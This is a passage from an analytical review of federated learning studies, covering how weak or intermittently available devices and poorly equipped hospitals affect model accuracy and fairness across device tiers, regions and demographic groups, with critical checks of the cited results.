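| Condition | Average accuracy divided by | Jain's index divided by |
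|---|---|---|
| Unequal devices | 1.13 to 4.1 | 1 to 1.96 |
| Uneven availability | 1.1 to 3.9 | 1 to 2.2 |

Abdelmoniem and colleagues conclude that unequal devices mostly hurt average accuracy, while uneven availability mostly hurts fairness. The ranges overlap almost completely, so this tendency has many exceptions.

With both conditions together, accuracy fell by a factor of up to 4.6, excluding runs in which the model failed to learn. *Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments* (Abdelmoniem, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version of the study, gives the accuracy below which a run counted as a failure. On handwritten characters, this cut-off was 17% and the baseline accuracy was 79.9%, so the largest fall that could be counted was a factor of 4.7. No other task's cut-off allows a factor much above 4. The 4.6 may therefore mostly reflect where the researchers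 set the cut-offs.

Jain's index can understate fairness when clients have few test examples. In the celebrity task, clients had about 21 photographs on average and kept a tenth of them, about two, for testing. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on any photograph from any client, chance alone lowers the index to about 0.95 with two test photographs per client. If the model's chance of being right falls to 60% for everyone, the index falls to 0.75, even though the model still works equally well for all clients. Some of the measured loss of fairness could therefore be a side effect of lower accuracy.

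The deadline is a likely reason that hardware mattered so much here when it had barely affected accuracy in the 2020 study. Abdelmoniem and colleagues looked for the shortest deadline that let enough phones report, and the server abandoned any round in which fewer than 80% did. On average, 55% of the phones in the unequal-device runs were low-end and only 1% were high-end. A longer deadline improved accuracy up to a point, especially when devices were unequal.

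The researchers also repeated the experiments with data spread evenly at random across clients and found the same general pattern. This suggests that much of the damage came from lost training rather than from losing a particular population's data.

### Five real devices

*Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices* (Mohammadi, Symeonidis and colleagues, 2025) used physical machines instead of a simulator. Five small computers, ranging from a Raspberry Pi 3 with 1 gigabyte of memory to a Raspberry Pi 4 with 8, trained a model to recognise emotions in actors' speech. The training recordings were again split evenly at random, about 940 to each machine. The two weakest machines used nearly 80% of their memory and occasionally dropped out.

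With synchronous rounds, the model took about 27,000 seconds to reach 75% accuracy. Asynchronous training took about 2,900 seconds, but the fast machines supplied most of the updates. When each upload had a small effect on the shared model, the two fastest machines supplied 62.1% of the updates and the slowest supplied 8.2%. When each upload had the largest effect, the shares were 80.2% and 4.5%. Some imbalance is expected because slow machines upload less often, but the server also gave their updates less weight for being stale.

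The effect on accuracy was smaller. The machines added random noise to their training for privacy, which lowered accuracy everywhere. Under asynchronous training, the slowest machine lost 1.4 to 4.1 points more accuracy than the fastest at the same noise level. The reported losses of over 14% on weak machines and 5.9% to 8.2% on strong ones come from different noise levels. With synchronous rounds, the losses were about the same on all five machines.

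Because the recordings were alike, even this gap does not show that the model worked worse for a particular population. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to slow machines training on outdated versions of the model. If all five machines received the same finished model, it would probably work about equally well on each.

### When data differ with the phone

A recommender system predicts which videos, products or advertisements a person will click on. In *Towards Fair Federated Recommendation Learning*, Maeng, Lu and colleagues (2022) examined one that served billions of people. They sorted users' devices into three tiers by capability and looked at the ten most common values of one important feature, such as a user's preferences. One value occurred mostly in the lowest tier, while another was common in the upper two tiers and very rare in the lowest. They call this link between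 hardware and data "system-induced data heterogeneity".

The researchers then trained a recommendation model on similar data, excluding low-end devices with less than 2 gigabytes of memory. They say Google used this cutoff for the next-word predictor in its Gboard keyboard. Users of low-end devices lost 17.6 times as much accuracy as the average user.

This figure is a ratio, and Maeng and colleagues do not give the absolute losses behind it. A ratio this high can arise when gains and losses nearly cancel out. For example, if the three tiers are equally large and average accuracy falls by 0.1 points, low-end users lose 1.76 points and the other two tiers must gain an average of about 0.73 points. More generally, if overall accuracy is the weighted average of the tiers and low-end users make up more than about 6% of the total, a ratio of 17.6 means that the other users gained on average. Excluding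 low-end devices would then have moved the model towards everyone else's preferences.

Also, the figure comes from a recommendation model rather than Gboard, and Meta's low tier may not match the phones below Google's memory limit.

This effect could not have appeared in earlier simulations, because they assigned hardware at random, which removes any link between hardware and data. Suppose a third of users have low-end phones, and that 60% of them mainly watch cricket, compared with 15% of other users. Cricket viewers are then 30% of all users. If the server excludes low-end phones, they fall to 15% of the training population. But if a simulation assigns the phones at random, about 30% of the users in each tier are cricket viewers, so excluding the low-end tier reduces the amount of training data but leaves their share at about 30%.

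### RF2, a simulator that restores the link

To study this on public data, Maeng and colleagues built a simulator called RF2. Public datasets record what people clicked on but not what device they used, so RF2 assigns each person to one of three simulated device tiers. It starts with the most popular item, draws a random probability for each tier, and uses these probabilities to assign the people who clicked on that item. It then repeats the process for the next item with the people who remain. A setting called $\alpha$ controls how unequal the probabilities tend to be. At $\alpha = 5000$ the tiers are nearly alike, and at $\alpha = 0.005$ people with the same tastes mostly end up in the same tier. The researchers describe the skew at $\alpha = 0.5$ as similar to that in the real system.

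They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. For each tier $t$, they took the relative change in AUROC, $r_t$, after a measure such as excluding low-end devices. Their unfairness score is the largest difference between any two tiers:

$$\max_{i,j}\, |r_i - r_j|$$

If AUROC falls from 0.60 to 0.54 for the low tier (−10%) and rises from 0.60 to 0.612 for the high tier (+2%), the score is 12%.

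On advertising data from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, excluding low-end devices had these effects on two recommendation models, DLRM and DIN:

| Model | AUROC with everyone included | Score with random tiers | Score with linked tiers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLRM | 0.597 | 1.84% | 29% | 15.8 |
| DIN | 0.594 | 1.06% | 43.7% | 41 |

The figure of 41 means that a simulation with random tiers would have understated the unfairness 41-fold, not that low-end users lost 41 times as much accuracy as anyone else. The underlying scores are still large, but they come from strongly skewed data. For DLRM, the score was 22.4% at $\alpha = 0.05$, so the 29% comes from the even more extreme setting of 0.005, well beyond the skew that resembled the real system.

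A model that starts with an AUROC of 0.594 drops to 0.5, the level of guessing, after a fall of only 16%. If the tiers started at about 0.594, a drop to guessing for low-end users would not be enough to explain a difference of 43.7%. Performance for the other tiers must have improved, or the model must have ranked advertisements worse than chance for the low tier, or both.

At $\alpha = 0.05$, excluding low-end devices lowered DLRM's overall AUROC by only 1.26%, from 0.597 to about 0.589. A developer who looked at no other measure might well accept the exclusion.

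Two other ways of accommodating weak devices had similar unfairness scores when device tiers were random, but very different scores when tastes and devices were linked. In the first, low-end devices trained a model with most of its hidden layers at a quarter of their usual width, and middle devices trained one with those layers at half width. The unfairness score was 0.045% with random tiers, 5.63% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 24.62% at $\alpha = 0.005$. In the second, weak devices trained the whole model but sent their updates in a coarser number format, and the scores were 0.044%, 0.73% and 0.78%.

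The dataset mattered as much as the method. With DLRM at $\alpha = 0.005$, the average score across all methods was 6.67% on the Taobao data but 0.64% on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Maeng and colleagues suggest that people agree more about which films are good than about which advertisements to click, which would make excluding a group less harmful.

### Does excluding weak phones always hurt their users?

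In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) put nine phones on a tripod in a dark room and photographed the same kinds of images on a monitor, so any differences in the data came from the cameras and their software. When they trained a model with the phones represented in proportion to their market shares, accuracy was 3.2% to 16.9% lower on the seven less common phones than on the two most common, the Samsung Galaxy S9 and S6.

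The model did well on the S6, a low-end phone, because it was common. It did worst on the Galaxy S22, the newest Samsung and the third most common phone in training. The researchers then left each phone out of training in turn and tested the model on it. Accuracy fell for the S9 but generally rose for older phones such as the S6. Kim and colleagues point to the lower resolution and simpler image processing of these phones. A model can apparently learn to handle such pictures by training on pictures from other cameras. The experiment covered only twelve kinds of object and did not include differences in what owners photograph, where a link with population would be more likely to appear.

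*Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*, a study of people's movements, came closer to Meta's result. It used two weeks of network records from 53,253 phones in a European capital in the summer of 2024, and sorted the phones into tiers by age, price and processor speed. Owners of high-tier phones tended to travel further and visit a wider range of places. They also supplied more data, with an average of 155 recorded points per trajectory compared with 99 for the low tier.

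Excluding the weakest phones reduced fairness by 16.23% but barely changed the model's mean error, which rose from 737.31 to 737.68 metres. The fairness score measures how much of the variation in error is associated with the phone's tier. The researchers report the relative change in this score rather than each tier's error in metres, so it is hard to tell how much worse the predictions became for someone with a cheap phone. They ran the training on graphics processors, so the experiment measures the effect of missing data but not that of slow hardware.

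A device's availability can also be linked to its data. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure*, give the example of phones in one time zone going offline together and removing a language from the training data. They emulated ten clients using availability records from real phones, and in one version gave each client a single class of images. When clients with similar availability failed together, only two remained at one setting. The reported accuracy was 60%, but that average omits the eight classes that no remaining client held. Counting those as errors would lower accuracy to 12%. The experiment shows how an accuracy figure can leave out a group, though one class per client is an extreme case.

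### What a phone reveals about its owner

The concern about underrepresented populations depends on who owns the weak phones, and the movement study is the only one of these experiments that tested this. It estimated each owner's home from where the phone spent the night, then looked up the neighbourhood's official deprivation rank, which combines income, employment, health, education and other indicators. Low-tier phones were more common in deprived areas, and the difference was statistically significant.

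The difference in neighbourhood deprivation between tiers was also very small. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.05 between the low and middle tiers and 0.03 between the low and high tiers. So whatever cutoff defines a deprived neighbourhood, the share of owners living in one differs by at most about 5 percentage points between the low tier and either of the others.

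This limits how much a hardware rule could change the mix of neighbourhoods in training. Suppose 35% of low-tier owners live in deprived areas, compared with 30% of middle-tier and 32% of high-tier owners, which is about as wide a spread as the statistics allow. Low-tier phones were 22.1% of the sample, and excluding their owners would lower the share of owners living in deprived areas from 32.1% to 31.2%. In this city, a model could perform noticeably worse for owners of cheap phones with little difference in performance between rich and poor neighbourhoods.

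The link may be stronger elsewhere or on a larger scale. In the same operator's 2022 records for the whole country, 40.6% of phones were low-tier, nearly twice the share in the capital. The researchers suggest that differences in wealth between the capital and the rest of the country play a part. Some of the gap could also arise because the national records are older and their phones were sorted into tiers separately, but a hardware rule might well exclude more people outside the capital than within it.

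A neighbourhood's rank is also only a rough guide to a person's income, and the low tier mixes new budget phones with old expensive ones. None of these experiments recorded ethnicity. They show that phone type can be correlated with tastes, movements and camera images, but they provide no estimate of how a hardware rule would affect any ethnic group.

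## Which hospitals can take part, and what happened when poorly equipped ones did?

Avent et al. and Horváth described the institutions in a federation as fairly well equipped. US surveys and several field trials now provide evidence to check this, although the surveys cover records and software rather than processors.

### What a hospital needs

To take part, a hospital first needs digital data in which each case has a known answer. In *Federated learning in low-resource settings*, Fabila, Garrucho and colleagues (2025) worked with eight centres in eight African countries on a model that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The centres in Ghana and The Gambia had no stored X-rays to train on, so the researchers gave them images from a public dataset to test the rest of the system.

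Labels are easier to get when routine care produces them. In *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing*, Soltan, Thakur and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recognise COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests at UK hospitals, which already had each patient's COVID-19 test result. They still had to send every hospital a specification of variable names and units. In *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, Dayan, Roth and Zhong (2021) used data from 20 institutions without carefully harmonising it, and the model still worked well, so differences in format need not rule a hospital out.

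The computing power a hospital needs depends on the model. The UK neural network had 27 inputs and ten hidden units, or about 300 parameters. The African X-ray model was ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with about 24 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the model takes up nearly 100 megabytes. Each centre had to download and upload it in each of 20 rounds, transferring almost 4 gigabytes in total.

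Hospitals also need a stable connection, which can matter more than a fast one. In the African study, the connection failed often, and the software, Flower, needed an open channel throughout and could not always resume after an interruption. Soltan and colleagues also had dropped connections and had to restart the process, even though their model was tiny.

Hospitals need staff who can keep all this running. Fabila and colleagues found that hospital IT staff knew the systems for daily operations but often didn't know the tools for deploying AI models. Training helps only until the trained staff leave, and turnover was common. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (2025) adds that organisations need money to buy and adapt AI tools, and procedures for maintaining them.

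Finally, the hospital needs permission. The UK researchers had approval from a national health research authority, and staff at each hospital group removed identifying details from the records. At Portsmouth, the researchers also gave the security team examples of the messages the device would send. In the African study, rules differed between countries, and some institutions hesitated to share even model updates because they feared losing control of their data.

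### Which hospitals have less, and whom do they treat?

According to a survey of 2,203 hospitals, 81% of US hospitals used AI of some kind in 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). But a hospital can use AI that runs on a supplier's computers, so this figure is weak evidence of how many could train a model.

A better clue to a hospital's capacity is whether it develops its own predictive models. Hospitals in a multi-hospital system were 43 percentage points more likely to do so than independent hospitals. This may still overstate their capacity, because Richwine and colleagues suspect that most "self-developed" AI is a modified commercial product.

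The gap by deprivation is smaller. Among hospitals alike in size, ownership, system membership and several other respects, those in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 percentage points less likely to use predictive AI than the rest (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10 points). Belonging to a system made a difference of 24 points, and using the market-leading brand of electronic records made a difference of 21 points. If hospitals in deprived areas are more often outside a system, their total disadvantage is larger than 6 points.

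*The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* (Snowdon, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) measures deprivation by where a hospital's patients live rather than where the hospital is. For each hospital, it compares the average deprivation score of patients' home areas with a rating of the hospital's digital systems from 0 to 7. The deprivation scores reflect poverty, education, housing, employment and car ownership. At Stage 0, a hospital has not connected its laboratory, pharmacy, imaging and cardiology systems to the patient record. In 2018 and 2019, 88% of the 2,247 hospitals studied were at Stage 0.

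Hospitals serving the most deprived fifth of patient populations were 5.9 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to be at Stage 0, after adjustment for size, location and other characteristics. Across the whole sample, this implies that about 7% of them were above Stage 0, compared with 13% of the others. If a federation admitted only hospitals above Stage 0, the share serving the most deprived populations would fall from 19% to about 11%. Excluding cheap phones in the European study had a much smaller effect, lowering the share of owners from deprived neighbourhoods by less than one percentage point.

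A real federation might be less selective. A Stage 0 hospital can have electronic records that its staff could export by hand, and many hospitals have probably improved their systems since 2019. The sample also had a larger share of small and rural hospitals than the country as a whole. The deprivation score does not include ethnicity, so the study cannot show which ethnic groups depend on the less equipped hospitals.

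Rural hospitals were also 4.7 percentage points more likely than urban ones to be at Stage 0, and small hospitals were 6.3 points more likely than large ones. About 56 million Americans live in rural or borderline rural areas, according to *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (2025).

These figures support the first two steps of the argument about unequal compute, if "resources" includes records, software and staff. US hospitals differ widely in these resources, and those with deprived patients tend to have somewhat less. The same pattern is plausible for processors and connection speeds, but none of these studies measured them.

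### What would count as a benefit to patients?

The field trials mostly compared the shared model with a model trained on only one hospital's data. The difference in performance measures how much a hospital gains from other hospitals' data.

To measure how much a hospital's own contribution matters, researchers would have to train the shared model again without that hospital and test both versions on its patients. To measure the effect of slow hardware, they would need another run in which the same hospital trains on the same data with a faster computer. Without such runs, a trial can show that a weak computer can take part, but not whether its participation improves anyone's care.

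### A £45 computer in UK hospitals

Soltan and colleagues sent each of four National Health Service hospital groups a Raspberry Pi 4, which costs £45 to £85, with the training software already installed. Staff followed emailed instructions and clicked numbered shortcuts on the desktop. Oxford, Birmingham and Portsmouth trained the model, and Bedfordshire only tested it. The University of Oxford ran Oxford's device.

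The training data came from 1,772 patients with COVID-19 and ten times as many similar patients from before the pandemic. A round took about 30 seconds for the neural network, so the 150 rounds needed about 75 minutes if nothing went wrong. The researchers then tested the models on 32,986 patients from the second wave of the pandemic:

| Hospital group | Type of model | AUROC, local model | AUROC, shared model |
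|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Logistic regression | 0.685 | 0.829 |
| Oxford | Neural network | 0.574 | 0.872 |
| Portsmouth | Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Portsmouth | Neural network | 0.622 | 0.876 |
| Bedfordshire | Logistic regression | none | 0.878 |
| Bedfordshire | Neural network | none | 0.917 |

The gains are large partly because the local neural networks performed so poorly. At both hospital groups, they did worse than logistic regression, a much simpler method, on the same data. They also seem to have had far less training than the shared network. The paper describes the local models as those from before federation, when each hospital made up to 50 passes over its data. The shared network then went through 150 rounds of up to 50 passes each. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training rather than from other hospitals' data.

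The trial shows that a very cheap computer is enough for a small model that uses vital signs and blood tests. Soltan and colleagues warn that more demanding tasks may need better hardware. All the hospitals had the same type of device, so the trial could not show what happens when one hospital's computer is slower than the others'.

These hospitals were better equipped in some other respects. They had electronic records, and the staff who extracted the data included specialists who did this work routinely. A hospital that was given a device did not need suitable hardware of its own or an expert to install the software, but it still had to provide the data.

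Birmingham added the most ethnic diversity to the training data. South Asian patients were 14.5% of its pre-pandemic group, compared with 2.2% in Oxford and 0.5% in Portsmouth. But Birmingham was not part of the second-wave test, in which only about 1.5% of patients were South Asian. Soltan and colleagues leave the effect on fairness to future work. They also note that researchers have to decide which subgroups to analyse before they begin, because only model weights and summary results leave the hospitals.

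### A Raspberry Pi among faster machines

Image models are much more demanding for such a device. *Federated Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning to Detect COVID-19 and Lungs Segmentation Marking* reports a 2021 laboratory test in which eight Raspberry Pis trained on chest X-rays. They did slightly worse than high-end computers at detecting COVID-19 but better at outlining the lungs. A slower processor should produce nearly the same model from the same calculations, so these differences probably reflect the training settings or chance.

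Fabila, Campello and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing AI in Africa*, put a Raspberry Pi 5 in a federation with faster machines. They trained ResNet-50 to tell whether a fetal ultrasound showed the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. The images came from two public datasets, one from hospitals in Barcelona and one with 450 images from five African countries.

| Source of images | Machine | Training samples | Passes per round | Local steps per round | Minutes per round |
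|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Computer with graphics processor | 6,549 | 10 | 8,186 | 10.5 |
| Malawi | Raspberry Pi | 240 | 3 | 360 | 26.8 |
| Egypt | Ordinary computer | 480 | 10 | 600 | 4.1 |
| Uganda | Ordinary computer | 360 | 10 | 450 | 13.0 |
| Ghana | Ordinary computer | 360 | 10 | 450 | 14.9 |
| Algeria | Ordinary computer | 480 | 10 | 600 | 14.8 |

(The local steps follow from the number of samples, the passes and the batch size, which was two images on the Raspberry Pi and eight elsewhere.)

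Four of the six machines were in Africa: one in Algeria, one in Ghana and two in Uganda. The Raspberry Pi was in Spain, although it trained on the images from Malawi. Egypt had no machine either, so its images were presumably on one of the two in Uganda. The trial therefore tested ordinary computers over African internet connections, but it did not test the Raspberry Pi, the weakest device, over one. The images were public, so no hospital had to collect or label its own.

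To reduce the Raspberry Pi's workload, the researchers had it make three passes over its data per round instead of ten and train on 40% of its images instead of 80%. Even so, it took almost twice as long as the next slowest machine, and waiting for it added about four hours to the 20 rounds. At the same pace, it would have needed about three hours per round to handle the workload of Algeria's machine. A lighter model would have shortened these times.

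Fabila and colleagues waited for every machine in each round so that all would contribute equally. Waiting does not guarantee equal contributions, because the machines took different numbers of local steps. If the server gave all six models the same weight in the average, Malawi's data would have an effective weight of about 3.4% and Spain's 77%. If it weighted them by number of samples, Malawi's share would be about 0.2%.

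Most of this imbalance comes from Spain's much larger dataset, and slow hardware explains only part of it. With equal weights in the average, a faster machine doing the same work as Algeria's would have raised Malawi's effective weight from 3.4% to 5.5%. But the Raspberry Pi also halved the number of Malawian images in training, from about 80 originals to 40, and changing the server's weights cannot make up for images left out of training.

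### Could the ultrasound test have included training images?

The accuracy on the African images may be too high. Because there were so few of them, Fabila and colleagues enlarged each African dataset about sixfold with rotated and cropped copies. They describe their training, validation and test sets as non-overlapping, but do not state whether they split the images before or after making the copies. If they split them afterwards, copies of the same image could be in both the training and test sets, which could inflate the accuracy. The sample counts fit either order, since Malawi's 100 images, for example, yield 240 training samples whether the 40% training share is taken before or after the sixfold enlargement.

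If the researchers made the copies first and then split them at random, copies of one photograph could be in both the training and the test set. Each test image would have five near-duplicates, and each of these would have an 80% chance of being in the training set. The probability that at least one was there is about

$$1 - 0.2^5 = 0.9997$$

For Malawi, with 40% of the samples in training, it is $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. The test would then largely measure how well the model recognised pictures it had already seen. This problem does not arise if the researchers separated the images first.

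Some of the results hold even if the dataset contains duplicate images. A model trained only on Ugandan images classified 39% of the Spanish images correctly, and none of those could be copies of its training images. This supports the finding that a model trained in one country can fail in another. The comparison between federated training and training on pooled data is harder to judge, because duplicates could have raised both scores on the African images. Pooled training was steadier and more accurate, though Fabila and colleagues call the federated model's accuracy comparable.

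The researchers list 6,549 training samples for the Spanish data, but the four categories they kept add up to 5,250 images, and they don't explain the difference.

The trial shows that a Raspberry Pi can train a large image model alongside faster computers if its workload is small and they wait for it. It does not show that Malawian patients benefited, because the researchers did not compare the shared model with one trained without the Raspberry Pi, or with a faster machine in its place.

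### Tuberculosis X-rays from eight African centres

The later chest X-ray study came closer to real conditions because six of the eight centres used their own patients' images. Nigeria had 1,726 images, Uganda 507, the Democratic Republic of the Congo 211, Mozambique 205, Ethiopia 133 and Senegal 98. The other two centres, Ghana and The Gambia, each had 250 images from the public dataset.

Researchers in Qatar, Bangladesh and Malaysia compiled that dataset. The centres in Ghana and The Gambia therefore took part without contributing any data on their own patients, leaving six of the eight countries represented by local data. The model's accuracy on the two centres' test images does not measure how it would perform in either country.

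Each centre first trained its own model. Nearly all the models other than Nigeria's gave every patient the same diagnosis. The Ethiopian and Ugandan models, for example, labelled everyone as having tuberculosis, so they caught every case but cleared no healthy patients. Nigeria's model detected 90% of cases and correctly cleared 85% of healthy patients on its own test set, but these figures fell to 67% and 26% on Mozambique's images.

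The shared model did better on balanced accuracy, the average of these two percentages, although the paper shows the scores only in charts. A model that gives everyone the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so most of the local models were easy to beat. The researchers could perhaps have improved them with simple measures such as giving more weight to the rarer diagnosis. The shared model was also trained for 200 passes over each centre's data, twice as many as the local models.

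Each centre kept 10% of its images for testing, which is about ten images in Senegal and 13 in Ethiopia. A single mistake in Senegal therefore changes the accuracy by about ten percentage points. The shared model was probably more useful overall than the collapsed local models, but the results are too imprecise to show how well it served patients at the smallest centres.

Uganda's X-rays were of visibly lower quality, possibly because of its scanners or the way staff took and processed the images. Poor equipment could therefore affect the data themselves, which a faster computer would not fix. Fabila and colleagues report that Uganda's images contributed without noticeably harming the model, but confirming this would require training the model without them.

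The study did not describe or vary the computers at each centre, so it provides no estimate of how much a slow processor affects accuracy.

### What small hospitals gained

Dayan and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 16,148 cases from 20 institutions. Their model, EXAM, uses a chest X-ray and medical records to predict how much oxygen support a patient with COVID-19 symptoms will need. For predictions 24 hours ahead, the average AUROC on each site's own test patients rose from 0.795 with local models to 0.920 with the shared model. When the researchers tested every local model on all the sites' patients, the average was 0.667.

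The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* lists 2,994 cases at the largest site and 24 at the smallest. Together, the three largest sites had 53% of all cases, while the five smallest had 1.7%.

Small sites usually had more to gain, since they could not train a good model alone. The supplement gives confidence intervals for the improvement at six sites. For predicting whether a patient would need oxygen, the interval for the increase in AUROC was 0.010 to 0.013 at the largest site and 0.078 to 0.094 at a site with 853 cases. But at the smallest of the six, which had 346 cases, the reported p-value of 0.083 is inconsistent with the interval, which excludes zero.

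There is less evidence for the very small sites. One had 99 cases, nearly all mild, and its test set contained only two severe ones. The shared model detected these two better than the local model and raised fewer false alarms, but two cases are too few to estimate how often it would do so.

Dayan and colleagues also made a comparison more relevant to a small hospital, which could use a larger institution's model instead of training its own. They tested models from five Boston-area sites on data from sites with few cases, and the shared model did better than these too. This suggests that the variety of the training data helped, not just the amount available to a single large hospital.

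EXAM provides evidence about hospitals with little data, but hardly any about hospitals with weak hardware. A major cancer centre, for example, might have treated few COVID-19 patients and still have excellent computers. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, lists many large academic centres, including Massachusetts General Hospital, Mount Sinai and the University of Cambridge. NVIDIA, which makes processors for AI training, organised and coordinated the study.

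### Gains and losses at 21 Brazilian hospitals

In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) included hospitals with more varied resources. They used data on 17,022 patients from 21 hospitals across Brazil to predict deaths from COVID-19. They report that computing and communication demands significantly constrained the work, especially at hospitals with few resources, so they limited the number of rounds.

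Of the three methods tested, logistic regression gained almost nothing from federation, with an average change in AUROC of 0.002, while a neural network gained 0.060 and a random forest gained 0.053. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, and in this version each hospital built trees in proportion to its number of patients.

The significant gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. At the smallest, which had 86, the random forest's AUROC rose by 0.368. The test set there had about 17 patients, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.091 to 0.631. At most hospitals the interval included zero, and at some the models did worse. The neural network's AUROC fell by 0.088 at a state hospital in Luziânia (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.153), so taking part can leave a hospital with a worse model than it could have trained itself.

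Gains depended more on the number of patients than on regional wealth. With the random forest, the average gain was 0.131 in the Central-West, where the study's hospitals averaged 468 patients. It was 0.095 in the South, one of the richest regions, where they averaged 397, and 0.025 in the Southeast, also rich, where they averaged 1,217. This is weak evidence about the role of wealth, because each region had only three to six hospitals and regional averages hide local poverty.

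Hospitals built trees for the random forest in proportion to their patient numbers, so the smallest, with 86 patients, built only about three of the 550. Almost all of its improvement must have come from trees that other hospitals built. It would probably have gained nearly as much by receiving the finished model without helping to train it.

### Hospitals that received the model without training it

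Two of the trials tested the shared model at hospitals that had not helped train it. Bedfordshire did no training in the UK study, yet the shared neural network had an AUROC of 0.917 there, higher than in Oxford or Portsmouth. Dayan and colleagues tested EXAM at three further hospitals in Massachusetts, two of them on the islands of Martha's Vineyard and Nantucket. Its average AUROC there for predictions 24 hours ahead was 0.944, above the average at the 20 sites that had trained the model.

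These scores show that a model can work well at a hospital that contributed nothing to it. They do not show that staying out is an advantage, since one hospital's patients can be easier to classify than another's. In both cases the patients were probably similar to those at some of the training sites. The UK hospitals were all in England and used the same routine measurements, and at least five EXAM sites were in the Boston area.

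Other clients can represent a missing client's population, as in the three-client example. A poorly equipped hospital whose patients resemble those elsewhere may need access to the finished model more than it needs to help train it. Its own data could matter much more if its patients or scanners are unlike any others in the federation. The Nigerian model performed poorly in Mozambique, which suggests that such differences can be large, but none of these trials measured how well the model worked for a distinctive population after its hospital dropped out.

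A hospital that receives a model also has to check how well it works locally. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* notes that widely used models for predicting sepsis and readmissions have performed differently even at hospitals in the same health system. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals to study how often hospitals make such checks. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and fewer than half evaluated them for bias. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* puts the share that tested most or all of their AI tools locally at 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias.

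Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test their models locally. The hospitals that would find it hardest to join a federation may therefore also be the least likely to notice if its model works badly for their patients.

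## Do federated medical models perform worse for some demographic groups?

Federated medical models often work better for some groups of patients than for others, but so do models trained by a single hospital or on the pooled records of all the hospitals. The few studies that compare these approaches do not consistently find larger gaps under federated training. No published study appears to vary the clients' computing power and report the results by race, sex or age.

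The comparisons matter because a gap may have existed before the federation. Suppose a federated model detects a disease in 90% of White patients and 80% of Black patients. If a model trained on the pooled records has the same ten-point gap, the cause is probably in the data. If the pooled model's gap is only four points, federated training accounts for the other six. A comparison with local models is more practical because it shows whether Black patients would be better off if their hospital stayed out of the federation.

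Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, reviewed 38 studies published from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 32 (84%) addressed fairness, 22 looked at differences between patient groups, and four considered combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex. The review included only studies that discussed ethics and counted a substantive discussion of equity as addressing fairness, so the 84% figure doesn't show how often researchers in the field measure demographic gaps. The screening numbers are also inconsistent, because 302 full-text articles minus 230 exclusions leaves 72, not 38.

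Few of the reviewed studies involved real clinical deployment. According to *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), most published studies of federated learning in healthcare are simulations with a single institution's data. Much of the evidence on performance by demographic group also comes from such simulations.

### Local, federated and pooled models on the same patients

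In *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare* (2023), Zhang, Shuai and colleagues compared how well all three kinds of model performed for patients of different races. They divided 6,882 records of Brazilian COVID-19 patients among simulated hospitals and predicted which patients would die.

| | Local | Federated (FedAvg) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between racial groups | 0.300 | 0.318 | 0.265 |
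| Deaths detected in the worst-served group | 12.2% | 36.1% | 39.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 57.5% | 62.3% | 66.2% |

The federated model had a slightly larger racial gap than the local models, but it detected three times as many deaths in the worst-served group. A hospital that considered only the gap might have declined to join the federation, even though joining would have helped its worst-served patients a lot. The pooled model outperformed the federated model on all three measures.

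These differences are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues tested on only about 1,400 patients, a fifth of the records, and gave no margins of error. The difference between 0.300 and 0.318 could easily be chance. It is also unclear what the gap measures, because they call it equal opportunity, which normally compares detection rates, but their printed formula compares how often a positive prediction is correct.

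### Two Florida hospitals

*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Park and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, covering 79,850 operations at a University of Florida hospital in Gainesville and 28,636 at another in Jacksonville. Its models predicted nine complications, including sepsis, kidney injury and death. The researchers simulated the federation on records they already held, and trained local and pooled models for comparison.

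The models' performance did not differ significantly by race, except for sepsis in Gainesville and in-hospital death at both sites. It differed by sex for sepsis, cardiovascular complications and blood clots at both sites, and for kidney injury and death in Jacksonville. It also differed substantially between patients over 65 and younger patients at both sites, especially in Gainesville.

The pooled model and all three federated methods showed similar patterns, so federated training is unlikely to have caused these gaps. Some of the age differences may not mean the model is worse for one group, because AUROC tends to be lower in a group whose patients nearly all have a similar risk.

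The main text lists which differences were significant but not how large they were. With tens of thousands of operations, a small gap can be significant for a common complication, while a fairly large gap can go undetected for a rare one. A finding of no significant difference by race is therefore weaker evidence of equal performance than it may appear.

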